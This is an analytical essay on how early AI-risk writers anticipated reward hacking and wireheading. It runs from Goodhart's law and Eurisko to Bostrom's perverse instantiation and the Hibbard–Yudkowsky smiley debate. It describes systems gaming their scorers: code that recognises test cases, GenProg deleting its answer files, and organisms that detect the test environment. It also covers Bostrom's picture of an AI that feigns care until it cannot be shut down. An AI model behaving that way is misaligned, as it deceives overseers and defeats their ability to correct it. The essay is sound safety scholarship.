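# What classic AI risk writings predicted about reward hacking and wireheading

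## Which writings are in question, and what were they about?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Wireheading is an extreme case in which the system produces the signal of success directly, without achieving what the signal is meant to measure. People who worried about advanced AI wrote about both for some twenty years before 2020, when there were very few examples in real machines. Their texts range from a mailing-list post of January 1997 to a long technical paper of 2019. The machines they describe differ a good deal from one another and from those now in use.

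### Learning from a score

Most of these texts concern reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a higher numerical score, called the reward. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, whether a program, another model or a person.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot earns reward for not seeing messes, it might simply close its eyes. A more detailed version shows how a robot could learn something similar. Suppose its designers want a clean office but have no instrument that measures cleanliness. They give the robot a camera and write a program that counts patches of dirt in the picture and awards a point for every patch that has disappeared since the last picture. The program is the grader, the points are the reward,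 and visible dirt is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. At first the robot moves more or less at random. When a movement happens to precede a rise in the score, the algorithm makes that movement more likely in similar circumstances, and after many thousands of rounds the robot sweeps. But because the points depend only on what the camera sees, the robot can also earn them by turning the camera to the wall.

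The textbook model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and a reward function turns the new state into a number. The agent's job is to maximise the expected sum of those numbers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that this model assumes the designer can assign a reward to every state such that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. The paper drops this assumption and works with two rewards. The intended reward would encourage the task, and the observed reward is the number that reaches the agent. For the office robot, the intended reward depends on the floor, while the observed reward depends on the picture.

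### How language models learn from scores

Today's chatbots and coding agents are language models that go through reinforcement learning late in their training. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes the earlier stages, in which developers train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular job. In one common form of reinforcement learning, people then rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that language models frequently exploited flaws in these reward models, producing text that scored very highly but that human raters thought was bad.

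Developers have since come to rely heavily on automatic graders. A program can test the model's code or compare its answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and another language model can mark an essay or a plan against written criteria. In a typical round, the model makes, say, sixteen attempts at one task, and the grader scores each of them. The training algorithm compares each score with the average, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the steps in above-average attempts become slightly more probable and those in below-average attempts slightly less. If one attempt passes the tests because its code works, and another passes because its code recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers, training reinforces both equally.

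Most of the early authors pictured an agent that represents its goal internally, as reward or as a utility function (a formula that ranks outcomes), and works out at every moment which action will bring the most reward or utility. A language model in training, by contrast, need not represent its score at all. The training algorithm applies the score from outside after each attempt, and the scoring usually stops when the company releases the model. Everitt and colleagues recognized part of this difference. They modelled agents that keep learning while in use and expected many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they left the details for later work.

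### The texts

Burden et al. divide the history of concern about AI catastrophe into a speculative period up to about 2000, a period when authors used decision theory and treated an AI as a rational agent maximising expected value, and an experimental period, influenced by deep learning, that began shortly after 2014. The texts on reward follow roughly the same course, though the dates differ by a few years.

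The essays and posts from 1997 to 2008 all argue in prose, without experiments. The earliest is a mailing-list post, *Superintelligences' motivation* (1997), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what could motivate a superintelligence with complete power over its own workings. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length document from what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how to build a benevolent AI and treated wireheading as one way to fail. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AIs will share certain drives, whatever their goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference version from March 2008, makes the case with the example of a chess-playing robot that resists anyone who tries to unplug it.

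**Formal papers and Bostrom's book, 2011 to 2014.** Much of the formal work starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that no computer can run. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its experience so far and gives a program *n* bits long the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so that simple explanations count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what four agents of this type would do if they could alter their own inputs. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard looked for a design that would not lead an agent to do this, by defining its goal over its model of the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* is about the difficulty of specifying values for a superintelligence. A footnote sets aside the reinforcement learners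 of its day because such an agent might wirehead and might never become superintelligent.

*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) surveyed the scenarios discussed at the time. It gives only two examples of wireheading by an existing machine, both from Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. In one, a rule earned a very high rating by adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed other successful rules. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, collected the philosophical part of this literature and brought it to a wide audience.

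**Machine-learning agendas and their successors, 2016 to 2019.** Amodei and colleagues, at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five practical research problems, including reward hacking, and thought people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) stayed closer to the older mathematics. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, put a wireheading opportunity into a toy grid world. An agent that steps on a particular tile can replace every later reward with the largest number feasible in JavaScript, about 10¹⁶. Everitt and colleagues, at DeepMind and the Australian National University, then tried to organize the problems and remedies into one framework.

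### Five terms and one robot

The term "wireheading" comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire into the reward area of a rat's brain and gave the rat a lever that delivered a small shock there. Yampolskiy recounts that the rat pressed the lever without rest, lost interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. A machine wireheads when it directly produces its internal signal of success without achieving what the signal is supposed to indicate. The office robot would do this by writing the largest possible number into the register that holds its points.

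Perverse instantiation is Bostrom's term for fulfilling a stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of those who set it. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, gives an example in which people ask an AI to make them smile and it manipulates their facial muscles. Or suppose someone tells the office robot to keep the floor free of dirt, and it locks out the staff because they carry dirt in on their shoes. The robot's camera works, its dirt count is correct and the floor is clean, so the fault lies entirely in the instruction.

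A delusion box is Ring and Orseau's imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They define it as a function *d*, which initially changes nothing. The world sends an observation *e*, the agent chooses the program for *d*, and the agent receives *d*(*e*). A robot with such a box could replace its camera feed with a photograph of a spotless floor, and the counting program would still run exactly as written, but on a false picture. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* applies the same construction to the reward alone. In the extreme case, the function returns one fixed reward whatever the true reward was.

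Reward tampering occurs when the system changes the process that computes or delivers its reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function (the robot edits the counting program) from tampering with the information that reaches the function, which is their version of the delusion box. People can also be part of the process, so if the robot's points depend on the office manager's rating, bullying the manager is tampering. The whole path, including sensors, code, hardware and human raters, is called the reward channel.

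Reward hacking is the broad term. It covers tampering with the reward channel as well as exploiting a flaw in the task while leaving that channel alone. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that makes messes to earn points for cleaning them up, or pours bleach down the drain because its reward tracks how much of its cleaning supplies it uses. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a more exact test, again with a cleaning robot. Suppose a clean attic is really worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, while the proxy gives one point for any room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then earns 2 points against 1 for the kitchen alone, though its true value is 2.5 against 3. In this setting, hacking is possible exactly when the two measures rank some pair of options in opposite orders. Perverse instantiation overlaps with reward hacking, since a designer can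 state a goal as a reward.

The early authors did not keep to these distinctions. Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking a generalisation of wireheading. Everitt and colleagues coined a narrower usage to exclude the gaming of a badly chosen reward, and Yampolskiy classifies the delusion box as an indirect form of wireheading. Even the robot that closes its eyes is hard to classify. Amodei and colleagues list it under imperfect perception and reserve "wireheading" for physical interference with the reward machinery, but under Everitt and colleagues' definition it looks like tampering with the input.

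### Forecasts, conditional claims and warnings

A writer can use the sentence "an advanced AI will take control of its reward" for quite different purposes, and how one would check it depends on the writer's purpose.

A statement read as a forecast makes a claim about real systems. Omohundro comes close to this in his abstract, where he writes that drives "will appear" in sufficiently advanced systems. Amodei and colleagues thought reward hacking would likely become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Everitt and colleagues expected reward tampering to become more common as agents grew more capable, though they noted that most agents of their time lacked the ability to do it. Observations can count for or against these statements, but none of them gives a date or a rate, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

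A conditional claim about an idealised agent describes how the agent will act if it has a certain structure and a certain opportunity. Ring and Orseau's result is of this type. It concerns an agent that no one can build, and it assumes that the agent has already explored enough to be sufficiently confident that the delusion box exists. Refuting such a claim means finding a mistake in the reasoning. A language model that leaves its grader alone is not a counterexample, because it may not meet the claim's conditions, and a language model that rewrites its grader does not show that the theory explains why. Applying the theory to a real agent requires the further premise that training produces something similar to the ideal agent in the relevant respect, and the formal papers mostly do not argue for that premise. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their causal diagrams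 can rule out a motive to tamper but can never establish one. Bostrom's 1997 post is also conditional, though informal. It assumes complete self-knowledge, complete self-control and a final goal (something the agent wants for its own sake) of experiencing reward, and it reaches the opposite conclusion when the final goal lies in the outside world.

A warning is a statement that something could go wrong and that designers should guard against it. For example, the cleaning robot "might" disable its vision, and a broadly acting agent "could in principle" assign itself a high reward. Warnings are the hardest of these statements to score afterwards, because if engineers take the advice and nothing bad happens, the record doesn't show whether the advice prevented the problem or the problem would never have occurred.

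Most of the texts consist of conditional claims and warnings, with a few forecasts, and a text can switch between these within a page. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted without qualification that AIs will protect themselves, but said that whether they wirehead depends on how the designer formulates the utility function. These writers can fairly be criticized for sometimes showing that an outcome was possible and then writing as though they had shown it was likely. Tomasik (2014) was more guarded than most. He argued that many agents would avoid wireheading, because they were either too dumb to know how or smart enough to see that it would defeat their goals, but he called the argument speculative and added that people who built such AIs might prove it wrong.

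## What did nearly everyone already expect, and what makes a claim more specific?

Long before Bostrom's 1997 post, economists, social scientists and programmers had seen people and programs exploit flawed measures. Someone who predicted only that this would continue was repeating common knowledge. When a new model games its tests, writers on AI risk deserve special credit only for what they added to that prediction.

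### Money, schools and nails

The best-known version of the idea is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. Charles Goodhart was an economist and Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. According to a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography, the first reference to the law is in his paper in the volume from a July 1975 conference in Sydney. He was writing about the narrower subject of monetary control. Suppose a central bank notices that one kind of money rises and falls with spending, and tries to control spending by limiting that kind of money. This fails, according to McIntyre (2000), a short note on the law's history, because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. Business moves into the new assets, and the bank is left controlling a number that has little to do with spending. The broader version that people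 now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics in 1976. He argued that the more heavily decisions depend on a number, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test, and when an evaluator caught them, they replied that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal. Campbell also cited Soviet factories, which made their heaviest products (the largest nails, say) when planners judged output by weight, and whatever was easiest to make when planners counted items.

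Campbell's version was fairly precise because it implied a comparison. People in Chicago distrusted the vote counts, which decided jobs and money, despite elaborate safeguards. They trusted the census, which had few safeguards but until recently had decided very little. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell's and Goodhart's laws both began as specific claims and that later writers stretched Goodhart's, perhaps until its meaning became ambiguous. The stretched version is also easier to confirm because it covers more cases.

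### Wiener's literal-minded machines

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem for machines that learn in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), fifteen years before Goodhart's paper. A checkers program could already beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener imagined an army that trains a machine on war games because real wars supply too little experience. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

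Wiener compared these machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and a factory gives him exactly that sum as consolation after its machinery kills his son.

His warning applied to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people cannot intervene before they have finished. People had better be quite sure of the purpose they put into such a machine, he wrote. An owner who counted the bottles every evening could intervene in time and would lose very little.

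In 1960, Wiener was arguing against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and so will always stay under human control. Many people would therefore have denied that a machine might find a strategy its designers had not foreseen. That became much harder to deny once programs had done it.

### Programs that gamed their scores

An early case is the rule in Eurisko that Yampolskiy later cited as wireheading. Eurisko worked with rules of thumb, some of which it wrote itself. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* explains that each concept had a worth of up to 1,000 and a record of its creator. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the rule, H59, was one of the first the program wrote and quickly reached a worth of 999. This excited him and his colleagues, who had to monitor H59 carefully to find out that it was adding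 its name to other rules' discoveries.

This was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He settled on a small layer of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. So by 1983 a published paper had described both a program that falsified its own credit record and the obvious remedy of protecting that record from the program. Eurisko favoured rules with high worth, and H59 gained worth by taking credit for other rules' successes.

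Simulated evolution supplies many more cases. A researcher writes a fitness function, which scores each candidate design, and the program copies the best candidates with random changes and scores them again. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 of the stories that researchers in the field sent when asked for surprising results. In one from 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, and scored them by average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

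Another example is GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. One set of experiments scored candidates by how closely their output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, although the programs were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare against, the test gave it and all the other candidates perfect scores. Everitt and colleagues would call this reward tampering.

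Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with harmful mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck.

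Evolution has no foresight, and the organisms had no idea that an experimenter existed, but people who saw only the results might call this deception. A prediction that AI systems will look safer in tests than in use is therefore not, on its own, evidence of special insight into advanced AI.

Lehman and colleagues picked these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often evolution meets the selection criteria in unintended ways. But they thought the most common source of surprise in their field was probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. By 2016 reinforcement learning also had a famous example, a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

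### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that people lump together as Goodhart's law. They write G for the goal and M for the metric, or proxy.

**Regressional.** In the simplest model, M equals G plus random noise, so picking the highest M also tends to pick high noise. Suppose that G and the noise are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. A candidate with an M of 10 then has an expected G of 5. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts on height alone and gets tall players, but not the best ones.

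 No imperfect measure escapes the effect, but it is mild. Choosing by score still improves the goal, only by less than the score suggests.

In **extremal** Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was built for, so anyone who relies on it to estimate storm damage will underestimate the damage from the worst storms. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

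In the **causal** case, someone acts on the proxy, and the action itself breaks the link to the goal. A planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. A teacher who alters pupils' marks changes the metric directly without improving their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training against it then yields longer answers that are no better.

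In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own goals exploits the metric. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Only the adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own goals, and it is the closest to what the AI risk writers feared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their 2022 experiments were not powerful enough for it, but found it entirely plausible that later systems would be. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a short online critique, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and that the original law does not seem to be about the regressional effect. Both objections seem fair, the second because nearly every measurement would confirm Goodhart's law if ordinary statistical noise counted as an example of it.

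The severity of the problem also depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same simple model, in which the measure is the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are not especially rare. The top scores then come mostly from such errors, and among those scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without an independence assumption.

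### When can a proxy be hacked?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* approaches the question from the other side and asks when a proxy would be safe to optimise. It extends the test for the cleaning robot, opposite rankings of some pair of options, from sets of rooms to policies. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness, and *J* is the total reward that a policy can expect. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

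*J*_true(π) < *J*_true(π′) and *J*_proxy(π) > *J*_proxy(π′).

The main theorem is that if the agent can adopt any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The cleaning robot example shows why randomness matters. Suppose the kitchen's true value drops from 3 to 2, while the attic stays at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the proxy at one point per room. If the robot can only choose which rooms to clean, the proxy is now safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But a robot that cleans the whole house with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing averages 1.2 points and a true value of 1.8. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets 1 point and a true value of 2, so the proxy scores the worse robot higher.

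The general argument, for policies that can take the past into account, is similar. Mixtures of the best policy and the worst form a scale from 0 to 1, and every other policy has a place on it. The kitchen robot is at 0.33 under the proxy and 0.44 under the true reward. Any mixture between those points, such as 0.4, beats the kitchen robot on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. This conflict is avoided only if each policy is at the same point under both rewards, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically. A separate geometric proof covers policies that look only at the current state. Considering only policies that come close to the best score does not avoid the conflict either.

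The result reverses for a finite list of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, some useful proxy is unhackable even though its ranking of the policies doesn't exactly match the true one.

The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the score and worsen the outcome, but it doesn't show that training will find that change. The definition also covers cases that nobody worries about, such as a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change but would get a low dishwashing score for doing so. The paper warns that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". It also cites experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

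### Five questions to ask of a claim

Given all this, a prediction about reward hacking needs to say something that Campbell, Lenat or a researcher in simulated evolution would not have said already. Five questions help to find out whether it does:

1. Which kind of system is the claim about?
2. Under what condition should the behaviour appear?
3. What would an observer see?
4. By what date, or at what level of capability?
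5. Who, at the time, would have denied it?

The answers can be rough. Wiener gave no date, but he said the danger arises when people cannot intervene in time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tied their expectation to more capable models, but did not say how capable. The most important question is who would have denied the claim, because even an exact prediction may provide no evidence for or against its author's theory if everyone else expected the same result.

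The claim "a flawed score will be exploited" applies to any system, from a nail factory to a chatbot, in which someone or something is trying to raise the score. An observer would see high scores and poor results, but the claim doesn't specify when. By 1997, hardly any informed person would have denied it. It is also hard to refute. The expected hacking did not appear in four of Pan and colleagues' nine settings, but a defender can always reply that more training would have produced it.

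The claim that "a system that understands its designers' intent will exploit the score anyway" covers only systems that can represent what their designers want, which rules out H59, Sims's towers and Ofria's organisms. It applies when an exploit is available and the system can tell that the designers would object to it. An observer could ask the system whether the designers would object, get the right answer, and then watch it use the exploit. The claim has no date, but it does set a level of capability, which is the ability to understand the designers' intent this well.

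Many sensible people could have denied the claim about intent. Lehman and colleagues observe that fitness functions often leave out knowledge that experts take for granted, which is how one evolved optical system came to include a lens more than 20 metres thick. It is natural to conclude that evolution exploits fitness functions because it lacks that knowledge, and that a system with the knowledge would stop. If so, reward hacking should fade as AI systems get better at understanding people, whereas someone who accepts the claim about intent expects it to persist.

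The word "will" still needs some care, since a single exploit by a system that knew what its designers wanted is consistent with the problem shrinking gradually. Comparing rates is fairer. If systems that understand their designers better exploit flawed scores much less often, given the same opportunities and similar pressure from training, that is strong evidence against the claim about intent.

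## What did "perverse instantiation" claim beyond the danger of careless wishes?

In Bostrom's account of perverse instantiation, a machine may know what its designers meant and do something else anyway. This adds to the warning that a badly specified goal leads to bad results, which Wiener had largely made already when he compared machines with the magic in folk tales. The claim also goes beyond Goodhart's law, because people who had thought hard about AI denied that such a machine was plausible.

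### Making people smile

In Bostrom's example, designers tell an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. The AI instead paralyses everyone's facial muscles into permanent smiles, which is faster and more reliable. The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, says the designers miss this possibility because people filter out such options before consciously considering them, while an AI may have no such filter.

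The obvious repair is to forbid the method. The goal becomes to make people smile without directly interfering with their facial muscles, and the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. So the designers give up on faces and ask for the thing that smiles were supposed to indicate. Told to "make us happy", the AI puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of people's brains. Bostrom thinks even this is rather inefficient. A more thorough AI would copy people's minds into a computer, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, and replay one ecstatic minute forever on fast machines. (He adds that an AI told to maximise its own reward signal might wirehead.)

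Forbidding interference with facial muscles blocks only one way of making people smile without making them happy. Asking for happiness directly avoids using smiles as a proxy, but people want many other things too, and a machine that maximises happiness alone has no reason to preserve them.

Yudkowsky had already told a similar story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner wants to get his mother out of a burning building. He sets the device so that a reset becomes less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

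A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought the problem was much easier. The commenter proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. Any perverse way of doing this would disturb the world, and the commenter saw no reason to assume that an AI unable to understand that condition would understand "make ten paperclips". This is a good objection if the AI takes its goals in English, but Bostrom had in mind an AI whose goals must be written in code. Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it, ultimately in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Defining a paperclip this way is fairly manageable, but defining "without disturbing the world" is nearly as hard as defining happiness.

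### Four premises, and what anyone can check

The argument rests on four premises:

- **Literalness.** The AI's final goal is what the code specifies, whatever the programmers hoped the code would express.
- **Power.** Nobody can stop it.
- **Knowledge.** It knows what the designers meant.
- **Indifference.** That knowledge doesn't motivate it, except as a means to its own goal.

The argument also assumes that the outcome that best satisfies the goal is one the designers would hate. The smile sequence is meant to make this believable. It does so fairly well for an AI that maximises something and has an enormous range of options, but less well for one that can do little except tell jokes.

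In a short passage, Bostrom argues that an AI could know what people wanted and be indifferent to it. He imagines a reader objecting that a superintelligence must see what people wanted. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he answers. But in his example, its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the code. It might still find out what they had in mind, so that it could pretend to care until it was too strong for them to shut it down or change its goal.

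Knowledge is the easiest premise to check in weaker systems, because anyone can ask a language model what its user would want. Checking for indifference means asking the model first and then watching what it does when a shortcut is available. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind, mentioning research in which AI models under pressure used tools that their instructions had ruled out. Because the rule was explicit, misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the behavior.

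Literalness is harder to judge in a neural network. In the AI that Bostrom describes, the goal is written in the program, where an engineer could read it. Training a neural network produces no such written goal, so researchers have to infer the network's goals from its behaviour and internal workings.

Power can't be observed at all in a weaker system, because the argument is about a machine that people can no longer switch off. *Superintelligence 12* adds that catastrophes of this kind require a great deal of success first, since someone must have built an agent of unprecedented competence.

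The pretending makes the claim even harder to test. If a weak AI behaves well, a sceptic will be reassured, while someone who accepts Bostrom's argument can reply that the AI is biding its time. Danaher complains that this idea has "significant epistemic costs", and he has a point, since good behaviour then hardly counts against the theory. Bad behaviour doesn't clearly support the theory either. An AI that openly cheats while its developers can still retrain it may well be indifferent to what they want, but it either has no long-term goal to protect or is protecting one badly, so it isn't following the patient strategy Bostrom described.

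### The galaxy of tiny smiling faces

Bostrom's smile example had a forerunner in a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. Fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Hibbard had considered some of the ways this could go wrong. His slides, *What is This Thing Called Love?*, specify that the machine should not work from a single figure for average happiness or be rewarded for killing unhappy people. It should be like a mother who values every child, and should leave people alone when they want to be left alone.

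In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with these values would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Suppose a network has learned a boundary that correctly separates its training photographs of smiling people from those of frowning people. None of those photographs showed a molecule-sized smiley, so nothing in training ensured that the network would classify one as "not a smile". Once the machine can manufacture these objects, doing so may be the easiest way to make its network output "smile".

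In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard argued that Yudkowsky's scenario was absurd because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley from a human face. He also expected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise facial expressions more accurately than people do.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that an AI doesn't get to review its code and hand it back if it does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." Even a network the size of a galaxy, he argued, could learn the same boundary if trained on the same pictures. A young AI can't tile anything with tiny smiles, so nobody corrects it for doing so. Once it can, a few frantic human frowns count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles. Yudkowsky also rejected the complaint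 that he had assumed a poor implementation. By that reasoning, he said, he could claim that friendly AI requires only a computer program and call the choice of program an implementation issue.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about the 2001 proposal. The contradiction disappears if the machine's values come from a recogniser fixed early on, and a separate, much cleverer planner chooses its actions. The planner can distinguish a smiley from a person while the recogniser still scores it as a smile, and Hibbard himself proposed hard-wiring the recogniser. But Hibbard had also published a revised version in 2004, in which the machine keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognises confirm its judgements. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He seems to have dismissed the revision too quickly, because continued learning gives people some chance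 to correct the machine's idea of a smile before it becomes powerful. The revision is still not a complete answer, because if the recogniser came to count the wrong things as people, it would start taking corrections from them.

The exchange also helps show who would have denied the prediction. Yudkowsky explained that the book's editors wanted him to criticise named people, and that he chose Hibbard because Hibbard had put the idea in a peer-reviewed journal. Others had made similar mistakes, he said, but mostly in conversation or on email lists. So at least one AI researcher was willing to defend the opposing view in print.

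Six years later Hibbard gave up the proposal for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that the real mistake was that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter had described in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in a later paper. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, and now also thought it was moot. But he had conceded that a machine could pursue a kindly goal, recognise human satisfaction correctly, and still do something terrible to people, which was most of what Bostrom would need for his argument two years later.

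### The wrong concept, or the right one without the motive

An AI that has learned the wrong concept of happiness mistakes a smiley for a happy person. It wrongly says yes when asked whether a smiley is happy, and more examples or a better understanding of human life should help. An AI that has the right concept but doesn't care about it answers correctly and keeps making smileys. Teaching it more about people doesn't change its goal, though it might make the AI better at telling them what they want to hear.

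The machine in Hibbard's 2012 note fails for a different reason. It has the right concept of satisfaction and pursues it, but its designers did not include in its goal a requirement to leave human nature alone.

Yudkowsky's smiley machine could turn into Bostrom's as it develops. Early on, it learns a wrong concept, which becomes its goal. It later learns what people really meant, but by then this is just another fact about the world and does not change its goal. The 2017 research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a human parallel. Natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction, but people who learn this do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent.

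For the same reason, examples of machines with wrong concepts are poor evidence for Bostrom's claim. If a vision system labels a drawing as a person, that shows only that it can't distinguish drawings from people. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* distinguished the genie of fiction, who deliberately twists a wish to prove a point about rash wishes, from an agent that pursues its stated goal and violates unstated ones as a side effect. Bostrom's argument concerns only the second case and doesn't require malice.

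### Brilliant and absurdly literal

Richard Loosemore developed Hibbard's complaint into a general attack on these scenarios. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring everyone's brain so that people were happiest sitting in bottles. He asked why we should call a machine superintelligent when it proposes the same thing.

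Loosemore's more careful argument starts from what a superintelligence would know about itself: its abstract concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, engineers may still be revising its reasoning methods, and it often has to cut a search short. The scenario works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care when its programmers tell it that the dopamine drip plan is an example of such an error. Loosemore says it must therefore follow what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, treating its own conclusions as beyond question, while knowing that they are not. He predicted that a machine built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

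The best reply separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about goals. A machine can accept that it may be wrong about whether electrodes cause pleasure, or how long the effect lasts, and investigate both questions, without having any reason to doubt that its goal is pleasure. When the programmers say "this is not what we intended", they are telling it something true about themselves, which it may already have known. A forum reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, similarly argues that people's dissatisfaction doesn't matter to an AI unless someone programmed it to use them as an external conscience, and that even then the conscience constrains it little if the programming is exploitable.

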